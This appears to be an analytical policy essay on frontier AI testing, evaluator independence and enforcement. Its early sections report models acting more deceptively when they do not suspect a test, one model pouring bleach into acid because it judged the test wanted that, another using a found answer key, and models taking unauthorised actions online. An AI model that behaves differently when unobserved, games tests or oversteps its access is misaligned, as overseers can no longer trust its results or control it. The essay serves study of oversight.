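Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes the most direct evidence, an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about being in a test, o3 took covert, deceptive actions in 24.2% of cases instead of 13.2%. In the reverse experiment, adding such passages cut the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. If o3 never suspected a test in real use, the original test would have understated its rate of covert action by nearly half.

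Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 models and added different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Since both warnings had a similar effect, the models don't seem to have behaved better because they thought they were being tested. Perhaps both warnings just made them take the request more seriously. Calling the situation hypothetical made some models more compliant, one of them by 30 percentage points.

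The robot tests are harder to interpret. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Some of that gap may come from the setting. Models suspected a test more often when they gave a single answer (19% of episodes) than when they controlled the robot step by step (6%), and they were safer in the single-answer settings anyway. Even if DeepSeek had suspected a test in every chat and never in the simulator, a 15-point effect would explain only a small part of the rise in its unsafe behaviour from 2% to 80%.

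Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In one episode, the same model reasoned that it was in a simulated test, considered that refusing might be the right answer, decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured bleach into hydrochloric acid. Li and colleagues warn that a model may behave badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different beliefs about a test lead to different behaviour, so a single figure for awareness is a poor guide to how a model will behave.

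Some researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested from inside the model instead of editing its reasoning. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain misbehaviour. This method may exaggerate how much this awareness affects behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found that the artificial neurons involved in awareness are also involved in refusing requests, so turning them down can make a model more compliant whatever it believes about being tested. A further adjustment restored some refusals while awareness stayed low.

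Awareness of being tested made o3 look safer than it was, it may have made other models look worse, and for many models nobody has measured the effect, so a regulator can't correct for it with a standard safety margin. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. A law that required such an assessment would need to specify what happens to the release if the evaluator declines to give one.

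### Claiming less

If testers cannot remove the gap between tests and real use, they can at least stop claiming more than their tests support. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the gap for each kind of behaviour as its rate in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. They then limit what a developer may conclude.

Suppose Heron acts deceptively in 5% of tests, and Alder's limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress deception by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is about 25%, well over the limit.

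Running more of the same tests would not reveal the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that even an average across test and ordinary conditions can completely hide the gap between them. One model might behave safely in every test and never in ordinary use, while another behaves safely half the time in both, and each would score 50% on an equal mix of the two conditions. A tester therefore has to report the results for each condition separately.

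How much of a claim survives depends on what kind of claim it is:

| Alder's claim | What remains if Heron behaves differently in use |
|---|---|
| Heron can break into this type of system | The claim stands, because Heron has done it |
| Heron acts deceptively 5% of the time | It did so in 5% of tests, and the rate in use is uncertain |
| Heron acts deceptively less than 10% of the time | The claim may be false, and Alder should withdraw it if the evidence points that way |
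| Any claim for which nobody can measure the gap | The claim stays open until someone finds better evidence |

To apply this, an auditor would write down Alder's exact claim, run the same version of Heron on matching tasks with and without the signs of a test, and remove the signs one at a time to see which matter. She would publish the original claim next to the narrower claim that the evidence supports.

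This would make safety reports more honest, but it wouldn't settle whether Alder should release Heron. The 20-point gap in the example is an assumption, and auditors will often have no way to measure the real one. Nobody has a record of Heron's ordinary behaviour when it gets a chance to help start an epidemic. Many of the most important claims would end up in the last row of the table, and the burden of proof would then determine whether Alder could go ahead.

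### What better tests cost

Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that outside testers can no longer rely on sending a model questions and reading its answers, at least when they are looking for deception or loss of control. It wants them to have:

- the model's full written reasoning, in which it may mention being tested;
- versions of the model with weaker safeguards, and permission to train it further;
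- the model's internal activity while it works, which may show awareness that the model does not mention;
- any controls the developer uses to suppress awareness during its own tests.

Its best evidence for the third item comes from Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview. Mentions of being tested appeared in 0.8% of cases, while the model's internal activity showed signs of unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5%. The o3 experiment also required deeper access than outsiders normally get, because the researchers had to edit the model's reasoning. Apollo Research tests models for AI companies and would benefit from its own proposal, but these examples strongly suggest that outsiders without such access will miss things.

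This access also creates risks. A tester who can see a model's inner workings could leak trade secrets, and a version with weak safeguards would be valuable to a thief. Apollo Research suggests isolated testing environments, but it leaves the technical details to later research and does not estimate the cost. There are separate disputes over who should get this access and who should pay for it.

Realistic tests also need realistic data. Williams and colleagues had access to OpenAI's private conversations, which outsiders don't have. When they used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for old conversations, but the result may not hold for models that work with tools for hours. To simulate OpenAI's own coding agents, the researchers gave the simulator a copy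 of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Souly and colleagues had to work out from the outside how Anthropic's coding assistant operated, and used their own institute's records as their sample of real use.

Time is another problem. The most convincing test of whether a model helps beginners do something dangerous is an uplift study, in which some volunteers attempt a related task with the model and others without it. O'Brien notes that such studies take too long to fit easily into the period before a release. They also need many volunteers. If 5% of beginners would succeed without Heron and 10% with it, the standard formula gives about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Alder could not recruit, supervise and assess 860 volunteers in the 20 business days that the European Code suggests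 for most tests.

### Which risks a gate can test for

Current tests give better grounds for requiring safeguards than for declaring a model safe. A model can hardly break into a realistic system without some hacking ability, so a gate can require stronger safeguards when Heron solves 22 of 40 hacking exercises, provided that testers check how it got the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6, during a web research test, identified the test, found the answer key and used it. A low score is much weaker evidence, because a model can fail an exercise for many reasons. If Heron solves only 8 of 40, a sensible gate would require more thorough testing before anyone concludes that it is harmless.

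Chemical and biological weapons risks are harder to test for, because testers can't let a model help someone make a weapon and the best substitute tests are slow. A gate can still work if it requires safeguards whenever the tests fail to rule out the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took this approach in 2025, adding safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help beginners make such weapons. Some of those models may have been harmless, but extra safeguards are a much smaller burden than a ban.

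For common misbehaviour in chat, such as a false account of what the model has done, simulated conversations could support a requirement to forecast and report how often it occurs. Alder would publish its expected rates before the launch and the real ones afterwards, and a regulator could ask about large errors. The forecasts can be wrong by as much as a factor of 21, so they are too rough to justify blocking a model whose forecast rate is just over a limit. They also apply only to the kind of use that Alder simulated, so a company that wanted Heron to control a robot would need to test it in that role.

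A pass mark for large-scale manipulation is hard to justify at present because researchers have little real-world harm to compare with test scores. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text, but they found that its use for manipulation in the real world was not yet widespread.

No current test can justify passing a model on sabotage or loss of control. The worst failures may be too rare to show up in any practical number of trials, and the situations that would reveal them look like tests. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that, despite their own clean results, a model might misbehave only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. Even one act of sabotage in 200 research tasks would give Alder good reason to stop and investigate Heron, but if there were none, the true rate could still be as high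 as about 1.5% by the rule of three, even if Heron never suspected a test. Alder should therefore have to show that it can catch and undo sabotage before it gives Heron important research.

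## Who runs the tests and who pays

Heron scored 8 out of 40 when Alder's testers gave it a plain instruction, and 22 after they did two weeks of extra work. A tester who doesn't want to find anything dangerous can therefore stop at 8 and report that score without lying. How hard she looks will depend partly on what she gains if Heron passes and who can dismiss her if it fails.

### Four arrangements

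Alder can test Heron itself or hire an evaluator to do it. Alternatively, a public body can assign Alder a licensed evaluator and pay the evaluator from a common pool, or the state can use its own testers.

| Who tests | What the tester knows | What it gains from a pass | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Nearly everything about Heron | An earlier launch | Alder |
| An evaluator that Alder hires | What the contract lets it see | Repeat business | Alder |
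| A licensed evaluator paid from a common pool | What the law makes Alder show it | Nothing, unless Alder bribes it or offers its staff jobs | The body that runs the pool |
| The state | What Alder shows it, plus classified intelligence | Nothing directly, though ministers may want Alder to succeed | Ministers |

Alder's own testers know the most by far. They can read the training records, look at failed experiments and ask a colleague what an odd result means. They may also find failures outside the model, as Anthropic did when it discovered and disclosed a long gap in its safeguards (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). But a tester who holds Heron back for four weeks costs Alder about $77 million, and Alder sets her salary. Anthropic has even had its Mythos 5 model review a company risk report. The model had access to internal messages,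 documents and code, but Anthropic had trained it and could switch it off.

A hired evaluator has a reputation to protect and perhaps other clients, which gives it some reason to be strict. But it also has to consider whether Alder will hire it again next year. The developer hires the external evaluators under the European rules, the auditor for the yearly audit in Illinois, and the auditors under the White House accord.

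An assigned evaluator has no such worry, but it may learn less because Alder's staff have little reason to volunteer information to an evaluator they did not invite. State testers have the same difficulty. Where the law gives them no right of access, as in the American voluntary scheme, they need Alder's goodwill as much as any private firm does.

METR doesn't fit neatly into the table. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies give it free access to their models. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million from donors in the six months to August 2026. A developer therefore has little influence over METR's budget, but it can stop giving METR access to its models.

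### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that it matters who runs and pays for tests comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat decided that state inspections were failing to control industrial pollution and ordered the plants with the most potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, sampled the plant's air and water emissions, and sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

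The court had foreseen the danger, so audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking the samples.

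Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 plants in the old system and put 233 in a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
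- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants in the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and true pollution in both groups.

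| | Plant hires the auditor | Assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, which makes a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the rechecks showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

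In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the higher figures did not come from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, from an average of 191. The legal limit was 30, which helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, a change that chance could easily produce. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest auditor because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

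The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, since the same plants had a history of breaking the rules and other samples from them were also far above average.

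Nobody can tell from the experiment which of the four changes produced the effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution at those plants jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the incentive mattered, but the researchers had not randomised that change. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For instance, if Alder's evaluator were paid from a pool but Alder could still choose the evaluator, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

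### From smokestacks to models

The auditors in the old system held government certificates that they could lose, but nearly three in ten of their readings still falsely showed compliance. Licensing did little good while the plants hired their own auditors, and the same would probably be true of AI evaluators hired by the developers they test.

A new payment system may improve AI evaluations less than it improved audits in Gujarat. There, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results, so a new payment system would have less to correct.

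Measurement is also harder for AI than for factory emissions. The auditor and the college used the same equipment at the same outlet, so a large gap between their readings looked bad for the auditor. If one evaluator's result for Heron is 8 and a second's is 22, the first may be dishonest or may have had fewer good ideas. Paying evaluators to agree with a recheck could then punish honest ones. A pool could instead pay them for finding weaknesses planted in a practice model. AI does have one advantage, because a factory's emissions change from day to day while Alder can keep an exact copy of Heron. If the first evaluator saved its tools and instructions, a second could repeat the work on the same model and then try to beat the result.

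A bigger problem is that an AI evaluator may examine too few models for occasional rechecks to catch false reports reliably. If a Gujarat auditor falsified reports on 15 plants and each had a 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one false report would be rechecked was about 96%. If an AI evaluator falsified reports on the only two models it examined in a year, that chance would be 36% at the same recheck rate. The authorities would have to recheck about four in five evaluations to get back to 96%, so they might as well recheck all of them.

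A small market also makes each client more valuable. One plant was at most a fifteenth of a full team's work, so an auditor could afford to lose it. An evaluator whose clients were Alder and two other large AI developers would lose about a third of its income if Alder left. Random assignment would help even if there were only three qualified evaluators, because an evaluator could not get Alder back by being lenient.

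### Licensed verifiers and levels of assurance

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence. That body's findings could lead to an order to stop a release, so Alder would care a lot about whom it hired. This arrangement resembles the old system in the Gujarat experiment, with a certified checker whom the company chooses and pays. Illinois bans fees tied to the findings, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor there may still want next year's contract. Congress could bring the bill closer to the experiment's new system by having the Commerce Department assign the verifiers, set their fees and recheck their work.

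In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out what an auditor should be able to see and define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They consider the lowest level the best existing practice as of January 2026. At that level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. She could report that the copy of Heron she received solved 22 exercises, but she would rely largely on Alder's word that customers were getting the same one.

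At the second level, she sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the whole company. At the fourth, she could rule out that Alder had deceived her about anything important. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, but concede that nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

The levels would have helped anyone reading about the Volkswagen tests. A buyer needs to know whether an outside laboratory only tested the car or also checked that it behaves the same on the road.

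To protect independence, they propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen auditors of American companies since 2002. That precedent is only mildly encouraging. Congress declined to make companies change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the securities regulator testified in favour. Eleven years later, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

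Gujarat changed how auditors were paid, but *Frontier AI Auditing* calls only for urgent exploration of alternative payment arrangements. Several of its contributors work for organisations that could do these audits, including METR and Apollo Research. They therefore have an interest in the market they describe, though they would also know better than most people what a developer can hide.

### Evaluators inside the company

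Most outside testers have worked by sending questions to a model over the internet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they work on site, with roughly the access of an employee. Nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses already have on-site inspectors. An embedded evaluator could look at Alder's live monitoring software, read its incident reports and ask the engineers why they had switched off an alarm.

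METR ran the first trial in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The second trial was the investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site and could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, in which one person from each group also found new weaknesses.

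Charnock and colleagues would make such visits permanent. Evaluators would continuously check how the company monitors its internal agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout development. They would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company could redact sensitive facts under a narrow rule but could not remove a finding for being unflattering, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the redacted material affected the conclusions. Serious problems that the company did not fix would go to its board and eventually, in the worst cases, to a government.

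Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to an arrangement of this kind, and Sam Altman has promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Both promises come from the company that would host the evaluators. An evaluator working inside Alder would know far more about Heron than a Gujarat auditor knew about a dye works, but Alder could still ask her to leave.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published two reports on Anthropic that show what a well-informed outside evaluator can do with a company's cooperation. One estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI doing research. The other reviewed what Anthropic had told the public about the same subject in August.

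METR worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of what it saw (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). This included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, but the most sensitive topics were off limits, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

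METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The figure was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of test scores. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

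An outsider without access could hardly have found this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that three of the models behind the estimate finished training between July and October and had not been released. Someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

Anthropic had given a milder account in its August risk report. The company said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the public version of the report, a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

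The doubling does not by itself prove the August statement false. METR compared October's rate of improvement with an earlier period, while Anthropic compared its research in August with the same research done without AI. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one, still less than double. METR criticized the public report as a whole, and readers have to take much of it on trust.

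Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's original report of about 100 pages. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including a detailed description of the data and an analysis of what might slow progress down. METR's only protection was the right to state what access it had had, that Anthropic had cut material, and whether its findings rested on that material. According to Infobae, METR admitted that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

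### What a reviewer without a veto achieved

METR quantified something the public had previously heard about only from Anthropic, and it publicly corrected the company's account within about twelve weeks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded the same day, saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

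Outside review did not stop Anthropic from making a similar mistake again. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. The models kept improving while METR was writing its review, and three months after the review, the same section of Anthropic's August report contained an understatement of its own.

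A reviewer with no formal power seems more useful for finding weaknesses in monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI would presumably rather learn of a weakness from METR than from an attacker, so they have a reason to fix it without being ordered to. A company has much less reason to welcome a finding that its research is accelerating faster than it told the public, especially if its own rules then require it to do something expensive. A veto, or at least a duty to correct the record before the next training run, would matter most for such findings.

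### Objections to outside testers

McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that details of what was speeding up the research would be commercially sensitive and might give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. His argument is reasonable, since a report that helped every laboratory accelerate would worsen the risk it described. But the same cuts would serve both commercial and safety purposes, so an outsider can't tell which purpose explains a given redaction. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to boards and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the unredacted text could at least check whether the missing pages supported the conclusion.

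Outside testing carries security risks that its supporters sometimes understate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models, running without their cyber safeguards, broke into real computer systems because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. In a separate test, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

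Testing in-house does not guarantee safety, because developers have accidents too, as happened with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. But every additional organisation with a copy of an unprotected model is another place where something can go wrong. This is a good argument for embedded assessments, in which the evaluator goes to the developer to test the model there.

Finding the people is harder. If six companies each hosted two evaluators for each of the three areas that Charnock and colleagues recommend, the work would occupy 36 experts, and the trials so far have used one or two at a time. Developers also want to hire these experts. Waiting periods between jobs would protect independence but keep some qualified people out of the work altogether. A common pool could at least pay evaluators well. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would cost Alder $2 million a year, and it would cost a developer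 with $50 billion in revenue $50 million. Until there are more evaluators, it would make sense to send the few available to the largest developers and the most dangerous tests.

An evaluator that depends on a company for its next invitation may soften its criticism. METR's record with Anthropic is mildly reassuring, because METR publicly criticised the February report and the company still gave it more access than before. However, outsiders cannot see whether METR softened any of its criticism. Companies that dislike criticism may also never invite METR, in which case its published reviews would make the industry look more tolerant than it is. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it, as thezvi pointed out at the time in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

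A law could reduce this dependence without giving evaluators a veto. It could require Alder to give a qualified evaluator, chosen by someone else, access for a fixed term of perhaps two years, and to explain in writing to a regulator why it refused any request for information. Alder could still be unhelpful, but it could not end the evaluation because it disliked the result.

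## Whether enforcement changes what developers do

A law could guarantee an outside evaluator two years of access to Alder, but Alder might still lock her out if the fine were small enough. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to think about this in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his account, people break a rule when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. If a parking fine is $100 and one illegal parker in ten gets a ticket, parking illegally costs $10 on average, so a driver who would save $15 by doing so will park illegally.

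### Ten minutes of revenue

Suppose Alder's larger rival, Birch, has $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $95,000 a minute. Birch could gain $100 million by skipping the tests in its own safety framework and releasing a new model four weeks early. The table compares that gain with the maximum fines under several laws and bills.

| | Largest fine for Birch | Equivalent in revenue | Chance of paying that would cancel the gain |
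|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | About 10 minutes | None is high enough |
| Illinois, one later violation | $3 million | About half an hour | None is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill), 28 daily violations | $280 million | 2 days | 36% |
| European Union, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days | 6.7% |

In California, Birch would come out $99 million ahead even if it were certain to pay the penalty. If a court counted each of the 28 days as a separate violation, the California maximum would rise to $28 million, still much less than the gain.

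In Becker's formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of paying it. A government could therefore save money by employing very few inspectors and threatening enormous fines, but judges may hesitate to take billions from a company over a missing report, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Large fines also do damage if officials can't tell who broke the rule, because honest companies have to fear them too.

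A fine may be the smallest of Birch's losses. If officials shut off all its models for three weeks, roughly as long as Anthropic's suspension in June 2026, Birch could lose up to $2.9 billion in sales, almost twice the maximum European fine. An order against only the new model would cost it about $75 million, because customers could go back to the old one. Lawsuits can also cost more than penalties, as they did for Volkswagen. Losses from damaged trust are harder to estimate, but a bank that cancels its contract after a scandal may not return.

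However, most of these costs arise only if the model causes harm. If Birch skips its tests and nothing goes wrong, nobody sues and no customer leaves. Executives who are overconfident in their model will expect that outcome. A penalty for skipping the tests is aimed at those executives, so its size still matters.

### New York City's hiring law

The oldest useful evidence about enforcing an algorithm-testing law comes from hiring. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. Like the state laws on frontier AI, Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer may keep using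 a tool that did badly.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may have decided that its software doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell which. An employer whose audit did find bias might also risk a small fine rather than publish a document that a rejected applicant could use in court.

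The city's inspectors did little to resolve this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

The difference matters because the department's staff and the auditors looked at the same companies under the same law. If all 17 were real violations, the department missed about 94% of them at companies it had chosen to check. The law allows fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, with each day counted as a separate violation. An employer that broke one requirement every day for a year could therefore owe about $546,000. If an employer the city had decided to check had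 a one in 17 chance of being caught, its average fine would be about $32,000.

Most employers had even less to fear, because the department mainly waited for complaints and received two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's information line, operators misdirected three quarters of them. Fixing the line would have solved only part of the problem, because an applicant who never hears back from an employer doesn't know that software rejected her, or that nobody audited it. People hurt in an attack that used Heron would be just as unlikely to know that Alder had skipped a test.

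### Why extra inspections did little in Gujarat

More inspections were one possible remedy for New York. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested that remedy on 960 industrial plants in Gujarat, the Indian state where they had also run their experiment on auditors. The pollution regulator roughly doubled the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants. It also had to assign the extra visits at random, so its officials could not choose where to send them.

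Plants that received the extra inspections complied only slightly more than the others. The researchers attribute this to the regulator already visiting the plants it thought were worst. They estimated that under the old arrangement half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The extra inspections, assigned at random, mostly went to plants with moderate violations. They led to few costly penalties because the regulator kept those for extreme polluters.

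Duflo and colleagues then used a mathematical model to separate the effect of the number of inspections from the effect of how plants were chosen. They estimated that inspections reduced pollution three times as much when the regulator chose the plants as when the same number of inspections were assigned at random. The regulator was still working from poor information, and they predicted that better monitoring of emissions would reduce pollution further.

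AI regulators have far fewer companies to choose from, so their problem is knowing what to look at inside each one. Suppose Alder has 400 internal test reports, 4 of which reveal something serious, and an inspector has time to read 20. If she picks them at random, she has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the four. A tip from an employee could lead her straight to one of them.

Random checks still help keep evaluators honest, because an evaluator who can't predict them has to be careful every time. A sensible AI regulator would therefore recheck some evaluations at random and use tips, incident reports and odd test results to decide where to investigate in depth.

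### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

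The framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the clause. It had written in the model's safety report that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

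Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks without help. If the case had gone to court, the attorney general would have had to prove a violation, so weak measurement and unclear wording would both have helped OpenAI.

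The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026 no official finding or penalty had become public.

OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by adding the words "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to its framework before the release, since SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. His criticism is fair, but such light requirements also mean that a fine would probably have led companies to edit their clauses more carefully, and it is less clear that any of them would have added a safeguard.

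The watchdog's next allegation was easier to check. In May OpenAI published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the requirements of SB 53. It committed the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

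OpenAI said it was "confident" that it was complying. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated at Hugging Face.

SB 53 did change what OpenAI did, since the company wrote a framework to satisfy it. The law also let outsiders compare a specific promise with what the company published, without special access. But three maximum fines would total $3 million, or about half an hour of revenue for a company of Birch's size. Publishing the missing tiers would have cost OpenAI very little, so the small fine may not explain why it hadn't done so. OpenAI may have thought the older assessments were enough, or nobody may have been assigned to check one document against the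 other.

### Europe's first requests

The European Union threatens larger fines and has started by requesting information. The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests later that month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers before the regulator, so he may well have seen the letters, but both dates could be right if the office sent them in batches.

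One set of questions concerned safety and security, including how developers use independent evaluators and monitor models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. Mätzler writes that recipients whose models pose systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

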